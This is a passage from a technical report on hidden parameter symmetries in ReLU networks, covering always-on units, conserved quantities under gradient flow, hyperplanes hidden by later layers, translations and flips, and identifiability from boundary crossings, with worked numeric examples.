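At h = (3, 1) both sides equal 14, and at h = (0, 0) both equal 2. The switching unit has reversed, and the always-on unit has new weights that are still positive. If the switching unit's outgoing weight were 3, the always-on unit would have to compute 6h₁ − h₂ − 1 after the reversal. No single always-on unit can compute this, because its weights can't have mixed signs.

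Proposition 5 of *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* describes this freedom for a layer with k switching units and r always-on units. It assumes that the setting is minimal and generic. Minimality rules out always-off units. Genericity means that the hyperplanes are in general position and that the product of the layer's incoming and outgoing weight matrices has the highest possible rank, whichever of the layer's units we leave out. Genericity excludes the coincidences from the previous section.

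Under these conditions, any other generic setting for the same function has exactly one switching unit on each of the k hyperplanes. Scaling the unit's incoming weight vector to length 1 fixes its outgoing weights, leaving only the choice of which side of the hyperplane it is active on. For each of the 2ᵏ combinations of sides, the always-on units and the next layer's biases must supply a particular affine function Ah + b, which requires UV = A and Uv + u = b, with no negative entries in V or v. Reversing the active side of a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights a adds awᵀ to A. Solutions for different combinations lie in separate pieces of the fiber, and some combinations may have no solutions.

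Theorem 6 of the same paper states which combinations have solutions and the dimension of each piece, not counting scaling.

| Number of always-on units | Directions the switching units can have | Dimension of each piece |
|---|---|---|
| r < d and r < m | only the original ones | r² |
| r = d ≤ m | all 2ᵏ combinations | r² |
| r = m < d | those for which the columns of A generate a cone that contains no full line | r² |
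| r = m + 1 ≤ d | all 2ᵏ combinations | m² + m + d |

The product UV has rank at most r, the number of always-on units. If r is smaller than the width of both neighbouring layers, reversing even one switching unit generically raises the rank of A to at least r + 1, so the always-on units can't compensate. For example, a single always-on unit between two layers of width 10 can shift its bias, but it can't compensate for any reversal. If r = 0, only the standard symmetries remain.

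When r = d ≤ m, the always-on units can copy the d inputs, as in the last row of the numerical example. The next layer can then form any affine function of the inputs, so every reversal is possible.

The case r = m < d depends on the signs. With one output, the columns of A are single numbers, and the cone condition means they all have the same sign. This is why the example above works with an outgoing weight of 1 but not with 3.

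The case r = m + 1 arises because a linear function with mixed signs needs more than one always-on unit per output. For example, z = h₁ + 2h₂ − 3h₃ can be computed as p − q, with p = h₁ + 2h₂ and q = 3h₃. Adding the same non-negative combination of h₁, h₂ and h₃ to both p and q leaves z unchanged. This gives three degrees of freedom, and the two biases add two, for a total of five. The formula m² + m + d also gives five. Mixing by a matrix X gives only r² = 4, one fewer, because A has rank 1 even though two units produce it.

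A minimal setting has at most min(d, m + 1) always-on units. If it had more, a smaller set could produce the same affine function.

All these changes also preserve the function of a deeper network, because they don't change the sums that the next layer receives. But Theorem 6 treats these sums as the final output. If the next layer applies another ReLU, it sets the sums to zero wherever they are negative, so further changes may also preserve the function.

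### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Moving along the fiber doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. This restricts gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. By Theorem 17 of *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, always-on units give a conserved matrix

Q = UᵀU − VVᵀ − vvᵀ

for as long as their incoming weights and biases keep the signs that make them always on.

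The proof in the paper uses the mixing symmetry, but we can also check the result directly. For each training input, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the sums in the next layer. If Σ runs over the training inputs, gradient flow gives

dU/dt = −Σ g(Vh + v)ᵀ, dV/dt = −Uᵀ Σ ghᵀ, dv/dt = −Uᵀ Σ g.

Multiplying the first equation on the left by Uᵀ and substituting the other two gives

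Uᵀ(dU/dt) = (dV/dt)Vᵀ + (dv/dt)vᵀ.

If we add the transpose of each side, the left becomes the rate of change of UᵀU and the right becomes the rate of change of VVᵀ + vvᵀ. The two matrices therefore change at the same rate, so their difference, Q, stays constant.

Each diagonal entry of Q is the sum of one unit's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights and squared bias. The scaling symmetry conserves this number for every ReLU unit, including those that switch. Mixing adds the off-diagonal entries as conserved quantities. The entry for two units is the dot product of their outgoing weights, minus the dot product of their incoming weights, minus the product of their biases. The calculation above requires only that the two units be on for the same training inputs, so the entry is also conserved for two switching units that meet this condition.

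Q is symmetric, so it has r(r + 1)/2 independent entries, fewer than the r² + r dimensions that these units add to the fiber, including those from scaling. Shifting a bias, for example, is a symmetry that restricts the direction of gradient flow at each moment but adds no conserved quantity.

In the table of four equivalent settings, the off-diagonal entry of Q is 1 − 5 − 2 = −6 in the first row and −4 − 15 − 6 = −25 in the second. Gradient flow that starts with this entry at −6 can't reach the second setting while both units stay on, even though the two settings compute the same function. The starting weights therefore limit which equivalent settings training can reach. This restriction is exact only for gradient flow on the training loss alone. Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, so it conserves Q only approximately, and weight decay applied equally to U, V and v shrinks Q exponentially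 towards zero.

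## Breakpoints that a later layer hides

A unit can also switch between off and on without creating a breakpoint in the network's output. The unit affects the output only through later layers, and wherever every unit in one of those layers is off, the output is constant whether or not the earlier unit switches there. The parameters that determine where the unit switches may then be free to change. Unlike the always-off and always-on units of the previous section, this unit does switch, so the redundancy can't be detected from its own layer alone.

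### Two units that are never on together

The simplest case frees a single weight. Take a network with one input x whose first layer computes u = [x]₊ and v = [−x − 1]₊. Its second layer computes

p = [u − wv − 1]₊ and q = [2 − u − v]₊,

with w ≥ 0, and its output is p + q. For x ≥ −1, v is zero, so w multiplies zero. For x < −1, u is zero and the sum inside p is −wv − 1, which is negative, so p is zero whatever w is. The network therefore computes the same function for every w ≥ 0. Grigsby and colleagues call two units like v and p "never coactive", because no input turns both on, and include such pairs in their 2023 list of mechanisms.

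The unit q keeps both first-layer breakpoints visible, and the function bends at −3, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Of the 13 parameters in the architecture (1, 2, 2, 1), scaling accounts for four and the function fixes eight more, which leaves only w undetermined. This agrees with Grigsby and colleagues, who say that a pair of this kind lowers the functional dimension by one.

Grigsby and colleagues explain the free weight in two steps. If the earlier unit is off, the later one receives zero from it regardless of the weight. If the later unit is off, it outputs zero regardless of what it receives. The second step applies only while the later unit stays off, which the weight affects. If the weight from v to p were 1/2 instead of −w, the sum inside p would be v/2 − 1 on the left, and p would turn on for x < −3. The function therefore stays the same only if the weight is negative or zero. At zero the two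 units are still never on together, but even a tiny increase changes the function far to the left, so they claim only that the weight is "generically" free.

This can happen between the first two hidden layers only if the first layer's outputs don't fill the non-negative orthant. If they did fill it, a second-layer unit that is off whenever first-layer unit k is on would always be off. Its bias and its weights on the other first-layer units couldn't be positive, because unit k's output can be tiny while the others take any non-negative values. Its weight on unit k couldn't be positive either, because unit k's output can also be very large. In the example, u and v are never positive together, so the first layer can't produce most of the orthant.

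If the boundaries of two units in adjacent layers cross, then generically all four on/off combinations occur near the crossing. So if two units are never on together, their boundaries don't cross. But boundaries that don't cross may rule out a different combination. For example, p is on only for x > 1, where u is also on, so the weight from u to p matters. But u switches at x = 0, where p is off, so if q were absent, we could replace u with [x + 1]₊ and lower p's bias from −1 to −2 without changing the output.

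### When activation regions merge

For two hidden layers, we can calculate exactly where a first-layer unit's switch shows. Let unit j have incoming weights wⱼ, let Wᵢⱼ be its weight into second-layer unit i, and let aᵢ be that unit's outgoing weight. Crossing unit j's boundary changes the slope of the output by

‖wⱼ‖ · Σ aᵢWᵢⱼ, with the sum over the second-layer units that are on at the crossing.

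If none of the later layer's units is on, the sum is empty and the function doesn't bend. If some are on, the terms cancel only when the weights satisfy an exact equation. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* gives the corresponding rule for any depth: with generic parameters, a piece of a unit's boundary is missing from the function's breakpoints exactly when some entire layer is off there.

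The activation regions on either side of a missing piece belong to the same linear region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives the example of a layer that is entirely off, which can merge many activation regions into one linear region, and proves that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions. Published counts need some care because papers define these terms differently. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) uses "linear regions" for the pieces formed when all the units' boundaries cut the input space, and then assumes that no two adjacent pieces share an affine function. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares the definitions and points out earlier papers in which the choice of definition led to inconsistencies.

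Merging can erase much of what an earlier layer computes. Consider

f(x) = [[x]₊ − 2[x − 1]₊ + 3[x − 2]₊ − 3]₊.

Before the −3 and the outer ReLU are applied, the sum rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and then rises with slope 2. The second-layer unit turns on only when the sum exceeds 3, at x = 3.5, so f(x) = [2x − 7]₊ and the bump doesn't appear in f. Moving the middle breakpoint from 1 to 1.5 raises the bump's peak to 1.5 and raises the sum by 1 everywhere to the right of x = 2. Lowering the second-layer bias from −3 to −4 cancels this increase, so f stays the same. The network has 12 parameters, but its function is determined by just a breakpoint, a slope and a constant. Near this setting, the parameters can therefore vary in nine dimensions without changing f, and scaling accounts for four of them.

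In this example all three first-layer units are on throughout the region x > 3.5, so they behave like always-on units there, and only their combined affine function matters. A left-facing unit such as [−x]₊ with a negative weight into the second layer would be off throughout that region, so small changes to its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight would have no effect. Grigsby and colleagues give a similar account of the general mechanism, in which a later ReLU can turn several linear regions of the earlier layers into one, and parameters that matter only in those regions lose their effect.

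Merging alone doesn't create a hidden symmetry, though. In the earlier example max(0, max(0, x) + max(0, y) − 1), the function doesn't bend along the horizontal axis for x < 1, where the second-layer unit is off, but it does for x > 1. Since a first-layer boundary is a complete straight line, the part where the function bends determines the rest.

Theorem 2 of *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* makes this precise for networks with two hidden layers, at least two inputs and at least two first-layer units. If any second-layer unit is on at any point of a first-layer hyperplane, every other generic setting with the same function must have that hyperplane in its first layer. To show which breakpoints come from which layer, the proof uses the points where boundaries from different layers cross, such as (1, 0) in the example. Three visible pieces meet there: the vertical line below,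 the diagonal to the upper left and the horizontal line to the right. Only the horizontal piece doesn't border the region where the function is constant, so it must belong to the first layer. Where four visible pieces meet, the two that form a straight line make up the first-layer hyperplane.

So with generic parameters, a first-layer hyperplane can move only if the second layer is off along its entire length.

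### The hiding condition

Let zₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ be the sum inside first-layer unit k, and let βᵢ be the bias of second-layer unit i. Definition 7 of *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* says that unit i hides hyperplane j if

Wᵢⱼ > 0, Wᵢₖ ≤ 0 for every k ≠ j, and βᵢ ≤ 0.

A parameter setting hides hyperplane j if every second-layer unit hides it. In that case, only unit j can push the second-layer sums above zero, so all the second-layer units are off wherever unit j is off.

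The ReLU on unit j is then unnecessary, because

[Wᵢⱼ[zⱼ]₊ + Σ Wᵢₖ[zₖ]₊ + βᵢ]₊ = [Wᵢⱼzⱼ + Σ Wᵢₖ[zₖ]₊ + βᵢ]₊,

where both sums run over k ≠ j. If zⱼ ≥ 0, the two sides are identical. If zⱼ < 0, no term inside the outer brackets is positive on either side, so both sides are zero.

We can use this identity to find other settings with the same function. First remove the ReLU from unit j. Then add t to bⱼ and subtract tWᵢⱼ from each βᵢ, which leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Finally, put the ReLU back. The last step is valid as long as the new setting still meets the hiding condition, which means that βᵢ − tWᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every i. So t can be any number with

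t ≥ max βᵢ/Wᵢⱼ, with the maximum over the second-layer units.

This is the translation symmetry, which moves hyperplane j parallel to itself and adjusts the second-layer biases to compensate. The paper's proof compares the old and new sums in four cases, depending on whether unit j is on before and after the move.

The smallest example with two inputs is

f(x₁, x₂) = [[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊.

The network's second-layer unit has weights 1 and −1 and bias −1. The three boundaries cut the plane into six activation regions, which merge into three linear regions where f equals 0, x₁ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ − 1, respectively. The line x₁ = 0 lies entirely inside the region where f is zero, so the second layer hides it.

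Replacing x₁ with x₁ + t and the bias −1 with −1 − t gives

[[x₁ + t]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1 − t]₊.

The original f is positive only where x₁ > 1 + [x₂]₊, which requires x₁ > 1. If t ≥ −1, x₁ + t is also positive there, so the two t's cancel, and the new expression is zero everywhere else by the identity above. If t < −1, the new bias is positive, and the second-layer unit turns on where both first-layer units are off.

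| t | Network | First unit switches at | Value at (3, 1) | Value at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ | x₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | [[x₁ + 3]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 4]₊ | x₁ = −3 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | [[x₁ − 1]₊ − [x₂]₊]₊ | x₁ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | [[x₁ − 2]₊ − [x₂]₊ + 1]₊ | x₁ = 2 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |

The hidden line can lie any distance to the left of x₁ = 1, and in the limiting case it touches the visible boundary. The two networks have equal outputs on every input, but at (−2, 0) the first unit outputs 0 in the first row's network and 1 in the second row's.

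Neither layer has a redundant unit. One first-layer unit can't be enough, because f would then depend on only one weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. The second layer has no always-on or always-off unit, so by the results of the previous section, fixing the first layer also fixes the second layer's parameters up to scaling. The freedom comes from changing both layers together. The compensation works as it does for the bias of an always-on unit, except that here the unit is on only where the compensation requires it.

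The line can move only if every second-layer unit hides it. Suppose we add the unit [[x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ to the second layer, with its own outgoing weight. This unit is on at the point (0, 2) on the line x₁ = 0, so the function now bends there and the line can't move. If we instead add [2[x₁]₊ − 3[x₂]₊ − 1]₊, which also hides the line, the line can still move. But t now has to be at least −1/2, the ratio of the added unit's bias to its weight on [x₁]₊.

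When every inequality in the hiding condition is strict, small changes to the weights and biases preserve it, so the parameter settings that hide a hyperplane contain an open set. The condition is sufficient for any width. It is also necessary if the first layer's outputs fill the orthant and no second-layer unit is always off. In that case at most one first-layer hyperplane can be hidden, because hiding a hyperplane requires a positive weight from its own unit and no positive weight from any other.

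A wider first layer can have several hidden boundaries without meeting the sign condition. With one input, the unit [[x]₊ + [x + 1]₊ − 5]₊ has two positive weights and turns on only for x > 2, so the breakpoints at 0 and −1 are both hidden. Signs alone no longer determine whether a breakpoint is hidden, because the bias also matters. If the bias were −1/2 instead of −5, the unit would turn on at x = −1/2 and the breakpoint at 0 would show.

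### Reversing the other units

If the second hidden layer has only one unit, the same identity gives a second kind of symmetry. Suppose this unit hides hyperplane j, and rescale the first-layer units so that its weight on unit j is 1 and its other weights are −1. After removing the ReLU from unit j, we can reverse any other unit k, since [zₖ]₊ = zₖ + [−zₖ]₊ and therefore

zⱼ − [zₖ]₊ = (zⱼ − zₖ) − [−zₖ]₊.

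Unit j absorbs the linear part that the reversal leaves behind. Neither the second-layer weights nor the bias has changed, so the hiding condition still holds and we can put the ReLU back, this time around zⱼ − zₖ. In the example, this replaces x₁ with x₁ − x₂ and x₂ with −x₂:

[[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ = [[x₁ − x₂]₊ − [−x₂]₊ − 1]₊.

| (x₁, x₂) | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | [5 − 2 − 1]₊ = 2 | [3 − 0 − 1]₊ = 2 |
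| (3, −2) | [3 − 0 − 1]₊ = 2 | [5 − 2 − 1]₊ = 2 |
| (0, −2) | [0 − 0 − 1]₊ = 0 | [2 − 2 − 1]₊ = 0 |
| (2, 4) | [2 − 4 − 1]₊ = 0 | [0 − 0 − 1]₊ = 0 |

At (0, −2), both first-layer units are off in the left network and on in the right network. The flip also changes the direction of the first unit's incoming weights from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which a translation never does.

Flipping the same unit twice restores the original network, because (x₁ − x₂) − (−x₂) = x₁. With n₁ first-layer units, we can flip any subset of the n₁ − 1 units other than j. Unit j then computes [zⱼ − Σ zₖ]₊, where the sum is over the flipped units. This gives 2ⁿ¹⁻¹ choices, including flipping none, or 512 when n₁ = 10. Each flipped network still hides hyperplane j, so it has its own family of translations. For example, [[x₁ − x₂ + t]₊ − [−x₂]₊ − 1 − t]₊ equals f for every t ≥ −1.

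*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* proves that these are the only possibilities when the first layer is no wider than the input and the second layer has one unit. If a generic setting of such a network hides a hyperplane, then the flips and translations, combined with the standard symmetries, produce every other generic setting with the same function.

### Why a second unit removes the flips

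With more units in the second layer, all of them receive the same output from unit j. Suppose the second layer has the two units

[[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ and [[x₁]₊ − 2[x₂]₊ − 3]₊.

To compensate for reversing x₂, unit j would have to compute [x₁ − x₂]₊ for the first of them and [x₁ − 2x₂]₊ for the second, and it can't do both. Flipping unit k would work only if Wᵢₖ/Wᵢⱼ were the same for every second-layer unit i, which isn't true for generic weights.

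The same conclusion follows from the breakpoints, by the argument in the paper's proof. The boundaries of the two second-layer units are the vertical lines x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 3 where x₂ < 0, and the non-parallel lines x₁ = 1 + x₂ and x₁ = 3 + 2x₂ where x₂ > 0. If a generic first layer is no wider than the input, pieces of different second-layer boundaries can be parallel only in a region where exactly one first-layer unit is on, and there they are parallel to that unit's hyperplane. Since the two visible pieces where x₂ < 0 are both vertical, the hidden line must be vertical too, and its unit must be on in the region that contains them.

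With one second-layer unit, there is no such pair. The boundary of f has a vertical piece and a diagonal piece. The hidden line is parallel to the vertical piece in the original network and to the diagonal piece in the flipped one.

The translation still works with a second unit, because moving the hidden line sideways only requires correcting each second-layer unit's own bias. In the two-unit example, the ratios of bias to weight are −1 and −3, so t can still be any number from −1 upwards. The paper proves that, for generic settings with at least two second-layer units and a first layer no wider than the input, the translations and standard symmetries account for every other generic setting with the same function.

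### Why the translation gives no conserved quantity

Mixing always-on units gave a matrix that gradient flow conserves. The translation is also a continuous symmetry, but it gives no such quantity. It changes bⱼ at rate 1 and each βᵢ at rate −Wᵢⱼ, and the gradient of the loss has no component in this direction. Under gradient flow, therefore, dbⱼ/dt = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ dβᵢ/dt, where the sum is over the second-layer units. If the weights Wᵢⱼ stayed fixed, bⱼ − Σᵢ Wᵢⱼβᵢ would be constant, but training changes them too.

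A conservation law from this symmetry would require a function C of the parameters whose gradient equals the direction vector of the translation. The translation doesn't change Wᵢⱼ, so C couldn't depend on Wᵢⱼ. But the derivative of C with respect to βᵢ would have to be −Wᵢⱼ, which does. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* uses this contradiction to prove that no such C exists. Letting the gradient be a varying multiple of the direction vector doesn't help. The derivative with respect to bⱼ would then be the multiple itself, and the derivative with respect to βᵢ would be −Wᵢⱼ times the multiple. Neither derivative could depend on Wᵢⱼ, so the multiple would have to be zero.

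The flips give no conserved quantity either, since they are discrete and so have no direction along which the gradient must vanish. Gradient flow can still move the hidden line during training, because changing bⱼ alone changes the output wherever the second layer is active.

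## Narrow layers and activations confined to a subspace

The translations and flips of the previous section changed the outputs of some hidden units. A unit's incoming weights can also change without changing any unit's output on any input. This is the fourth mechanism that Grigsby and colleagues listed in 2023. It occurs when the previous layer's outputs satisfy a linear equation wherever the unit is on.

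Suppose the first layer computes y₁ = [x]₊ and y₂ = [x − 1]₊, and a second-layer unit computes [y₁ + y₂ − 3]₊. The pair (y₁, y₂) is a point in the plane. As x increases, the point stays at the origin until x = 0, moves along the horizontal axis to (1, 0), and then follows the line y₁ − y₂ = 1. The unit turns on at x = 2, when the point reaches (2, 1). So y₁ − y₂ − 1 is zero whenever the unit is on, and we can add any multiple s of it to the sum inside the unit:

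[(1 + s)y₁ + (1 − s)y₂ − 3 − s]₊.

For x ≥ 1 the sum is 2x − 4 whatever s is. For x ≤ 0 it is −3 − s, and between 0 and 1 it changes linearly from −3 − s to −2. The unit therefore computes the same function of x for every s > −3.

| s | Sum inside the unit | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y₁ + y₂ − 3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2y₁ − 4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 2y₂ − 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
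| 3 | 4y₁ − 2y₂ − 6 | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −4 | −3y₁ + 5y₂ + 1 | 1 (wrong) | −2 | 0 | 2 |

From its weights, the unit appears to have a different role in each of the first four rows. It adds y₁ and y₂ in the first row, gives one of them zero weight in each of the next two, and subtracts y₂ in the fourth. Changing s rotates the unit's switching line in the plane about the point (2, 1).

This freedom remains whatever the rest of the network does, because the unit's output never changes. For example, we can add a second unit, [y₁ − 2y₂ + 1]₊, which is on for x < 3, and output the sum of the two. The function then bends at 0, 1, 2 and 3. For nearby parameters, eight numbers describe the function: four breakpoints, three independent slopes and a constant. The network has 13 parameters, so the fiber has five dimensions, four from scaling and one from s.

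The activations of a layer of n units, meaning their outputs on one input, form a point in n-dimensional space. If the activations that turn on a unit in the next layer span a flat subspace of dimension k, only k + 1 combinations of that unit's n weights and bias affect its output while it is on. The other n − k combinations can change without affecting its output, as long as the unit stays off wherever it was off. Pairs of units that are never on together, described in the previous section, are a special case. If first-layer unit v is off whenever the later unit is on, those activations satisfy y_v = 0, where y_v is the output of v, so adding a multiple of y_v to the later unit's input changes only the weight from v.

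### The conditions for a rotation

Proposition 5.1 in the 2023 paper gives conditions under which such a rotation exists in any layer. Let A(y) = w·y + b be the sum inside the unit, where y is the previous layer's activation, and let H be the hyperplane A(y) = 0. The proposition has three hypotheses:

- Some hyperplane S contains every activation at which A(y) ≥ 0.
- S and H are in general position, so they cross and are not the same hyperplane.
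- The set of activations contains no ray, or half-line, parallel to H.

Then there is a one-parameter family of different hyperplanes that all give the unit the same output on any given network input. The paper states the first hypothesis in terms of the unit's output, which is never negative, but its proof uses the sum before the ReLU, as this report does.

To construct the family, choose a point p where S and H cross and a vector o perpendicular to S, and define

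A_t(y) = A(y) + t·o·(y − p).

The added term is zero on S, so the unit's output stays the same wherever the unit was active. In the example, p = (2, 1), o = (1, −1) and t = s.

We also have to check that no other activation turns the unit on. The activations that leave the unit off form finitely many polyhedra. By the first hypothesis, these polyhedra can touch H only inside S, where A_t equals A. Their other corners lie a positive distance from H, so a small enough t keeps them on the side where the unit is off. Some polyhedra extend to infinity, but the third hypothesis ensures that A decreases steadily along their rays, and a small enough t can't reverse that decrease.

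The third hypothesis excludes cases like the previous section's unit [u − wv − 1]₊ at w = 0. Far to the left, the activations form a ray along the v-axis, parallel to the line u = 1 where the unit switches, so even a tiny positive weight on v turns the unit on there.

However, the third hypothesis is stricter than necessary. With two or more inputs, a unit's boundary often extends to infinity, and the activations along it can form a ray inside H. For example, let y₁ = [x₁]₊, y₂ = [x₁ − 1]₊ and y₃ = [x₂]₊, and consider the unit [y₁ + y₂ − y₃ − 3]₊. For x₂ > 0, the activations on its boundary are (2 + x₂/2, 1 + x₂/2, x₂), which form such a ray. The hypothesis fails, but adding s(y₁ − y₂ − 1) still preserves the unit's output for every s > −3. This ray is also parallel to S, so the added term doesn't grow along it. The proof works if we exclude only rays that are parallel to H but not to S.

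### What confines the activations

On each activation region, a layer's activations are an affine function of the input. The function's matrix is a product of weight matrices with the rows of off units set to zero. Its rank can't exceed the number of inputs or the number of units that are on in any layer up to that one. Grigsby and colleagues show in Proposition 4.3 that, for almost all parameters of a network with no layer narrower than its input, the region's image has the largest dimension these limits allow. Grillo and Montúfar include a similar rank condition in their definition of a generic setting. Activations can therefore be confined to a subspace even at generic settings.

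| What limits the dimension | Dimension of the region's image | After a small change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The network has n₀ inputs | at most n₀ | the limit remains |
| An earlier layer has m units | at most m | the limit remains |
| Only c units of some layer are on in the region | at most c | the limit remains |
| An earlier weight matrix has rank r, less than its size allows | at most r | the limit usually disappears |

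Off units can make a wide network effectively narrow in some regions of input space. Suppose a network has ten inputs and ten units in every hidden layer. In a region where only three first-layer units are on, the second layer's activations vary in at most three dimensions, even if seven second-layer units are on. If a third-layer unit is on only within that region, at least seven combinations of its incoming weights and bias are free.

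A low-rank weight matrix has the same effect, but only at exceptional settings. Suppose the network with y₁ = [x]₊ and y₂ = [x − 1]₊ has a second input, z, that neither unit uses. The first layer's weight matrix then has rank one, and the rotation works as before. But if we change y₂ to [x + 0.01z − 1]₊, then y₁ − y₂ − 1 equals −0.01z where both units are on, so the rotation adds −0.01sz to the sum and changes the function. With only one input, the rotation still works after small changes to the first layer, because the activations still end in a straight ray and the second-layer unit still turns on only along that ray. These two units therefore give an open set of exceptions when the network has one input, but a set of measure zero when it has two.

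The symmetry still holds approximately near such an exceptional setting. If o has length 1, the rotation changes the sum inside the unit by |t| times the activation's distance from S, so it changes the sum by at most 0.01|t| for activations within 0.01 of S.

### Why a narrow layer need not cause a hidden symmetry

The limits in the table apply to one activation region at a time. Images of different regions can lie in different directions and together span the layer's whole space. With one input and a first layer that computes [x]₊, [x − 1]₊ and [x − 2]₊, the activations follow a path from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1) and beyond. Each piece is straight, but together the pieces span all three dimensions.

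A second-layer unit's freedom depends on how much of this path turns it on. If it is on for all x > −1, its weight vector cannot rotate. If it is on only for x > 1.5, the activations it receives while on lie in a plane, which leaves one free direction. If it is on only for x > 2.5, they lie on a line, which leaves two. In general, if a network has one input and a unit is on over a single interval, the path must bend at least n − 1 times within that interval to fix the unit's n weights and bias up to scale.

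An earlier narrow layer acts like a narrow input for the layers after it. The next layer isn't affected, since the activations of two units, for example, can fill a two-dimensional quadrant. The problem can arise one layer later, if a wider layer maps that quadrant into a space with more dimensions. This can't happen when each layer is narrower than the one before. In 2022 Grigsby and colleagues proved that every such architecture has parameter settings whose functional dimension equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. At these settings, scaling is, to first order, the only continuous way to change the parameters without changing the function.

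Architectures that widen and then narrow were harder to settle. In 2023, Grigsby and colleagues gave an unresolved example with three hidden layers, the first wider than the input and the second narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar's 2026 theorem covers this case if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Their construction makes the activations bend often enough to span each layer's space.

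### Layers of width one

If a hidden layer has only one unit, every later unit depends on the input only through a single number h ≥ 0. Generically, two later units switch at different values of h, so no input lies on both boundaries. For example, with two inputs and h = [x₁ + x₂]₊, all the boundaries are parallel lines of the form x₁ + x₂ = constant. The previous section used the points where boundaries cross to identify which layer each breakpoint came from, but after a layer of width one there are no such crossings.

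The positions and slopes of the breakpoints can still be enough. Consider a network of architecture (1, 1, 2, 1) with h = [x]₊ and

f(x) = [1 − h]₊ + 3[h − 2]₊.

This function equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1, stays there until x = 2 and then rises with slope 3. Its three breakpoints require all three hidden units. Since f keeps rising on the far right, the first-layer unit must be on there. It is then off to the left of its breakpoint, where f must be constant, so that breakpoint is at 0. The second-layer units then switch at 1 and 2, where the slope of f increases by 1 and 3. The slope of −1 between 0 and 1 is possible only if the unit at 1 is on below its breakpoint and the unit at 2 is on above its own. The setting is therefore identifiable.

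Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with a width-one layer have no identifiable setting at all. They call this "somewhat speculative" and reason that, because the crossings are missing, the function may determine the breakpoints but not the units that produce them. They also conjecture that every architecture has at least one setting whose fiber is finite up to standard symmetries. They present both conjectures as open, but we can check them as worded on networks in which every layer has width one.

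With two hidden layers, architecture (1, 1, 1, 1), we have

[1 − [x]₊]₊ = 1 − [1 − [1 − x]₊]₊.

Both sides equal 1 for x ≤ 0, 1 − x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x ≥ 1. The first-layer unit is on for x > 0 in the left-hand expression and for x < 1 in the right-hand one. The same exchange works for every function with two breakpoints that this architecture can compute. If the function has fewer breakpoints, then a weight is zero, the second unit is always off or always on, or the second layer hides the first unit's breakpoint. Each of these cases leaves a parameter free. This architecture therefore has no identifiable parameter setting, which confirms the first conjecture as worded.

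The second conjecture fails for the architecture (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has three hidden layers. In 2022 Grigsby and colleagues showed that a chain of single units can compute only constants, functions with one breakpoint and a flat side, and ramps between two constant levels. Another unit can cut off part of a ramp or reverse it, but it can't add a third breakpoint. Two breakpoints and two levels describe any ramp, so the functional dimension never exceeds 4, however long the chain. Their networks have a ReLU on the output, but the limit is the same for an affine output. The network with three hidden layers has eight parameters and three scale factors, so its functional dimension would have to be 5 for rescaling to be the only continuous freedom.

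The extra freedom is easy to find. The first two hidden units can already produce every function that the chain can compute, up to an affine change of the output. The third can then be always on, with any bias t ≥ 0 that the output bias cancels:

[[1 − [x]₊]₊ + t]₊ − t = [1 − [x]₊]₊.

Every function of this architecture therefore has an infinite fiber, even after we account for scaling. The (1, 1, 2, 1) network, which combines width-one layers with a wider one, does have identifiable settings, but these chains don't show whether other architectures of this kind do.

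## Where hidden symmetries are provably absent

Every mechanism described so far relies on a part of the network that the function doesn't fully determine, such as a breakpoint that a later layer hides. To prove that a setting is identifiable, we have to show that the function determines every weight. In a deep network, we can recover the weights from the points where the boundaries of units in adjacent layers cross.

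### Reading weights off a crossing

Take a network with inputs x and y, a first layer u = [x]₊ and v = [y]₊, and a second layer

p = [u + v − 1]₊ and q = [3 − u − 2v]₊,

with output f = p + 2q. The boundary of p crosses the line y = 0, where v switches, at the point (1, 0). Four activation regions meet there, and f has a different gradient on each.

| | p off | p on | Change when p turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
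| v on (y > 0) | (−2, −4) | (−1, −3) | (1, 1) |
| v off (y < 0) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Suppose we know f but not the weights. Two lines of breakpoints cross at the point (1, 0). One is straight, and the other turns there, from perpendicular to the vector (1, 0) below the crossing to perpendicular to (1, 1) above it. A unit's boundary turns only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit, so the straight line must come from the earlier layer. Its position determines the incoming weights and bias of v, up to a factor.

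The turn gives the weight from v to p. The change in the last column is p's outgoing weight times the gradient of the sum inside p. This change grows by (0, 1) when v turns on. If we use the scaling symmetry to set v's incoming weights to (0, 1) and p's outgoing weight to 1, the weight from v to p must be 1. The boundary of p also crosses x = 0, at (0, 1), which gives the weight from u to p in the same way. The boundary of q crosses the two lines at (3, 0) and (0, 1.5), which give its two incoming weights.

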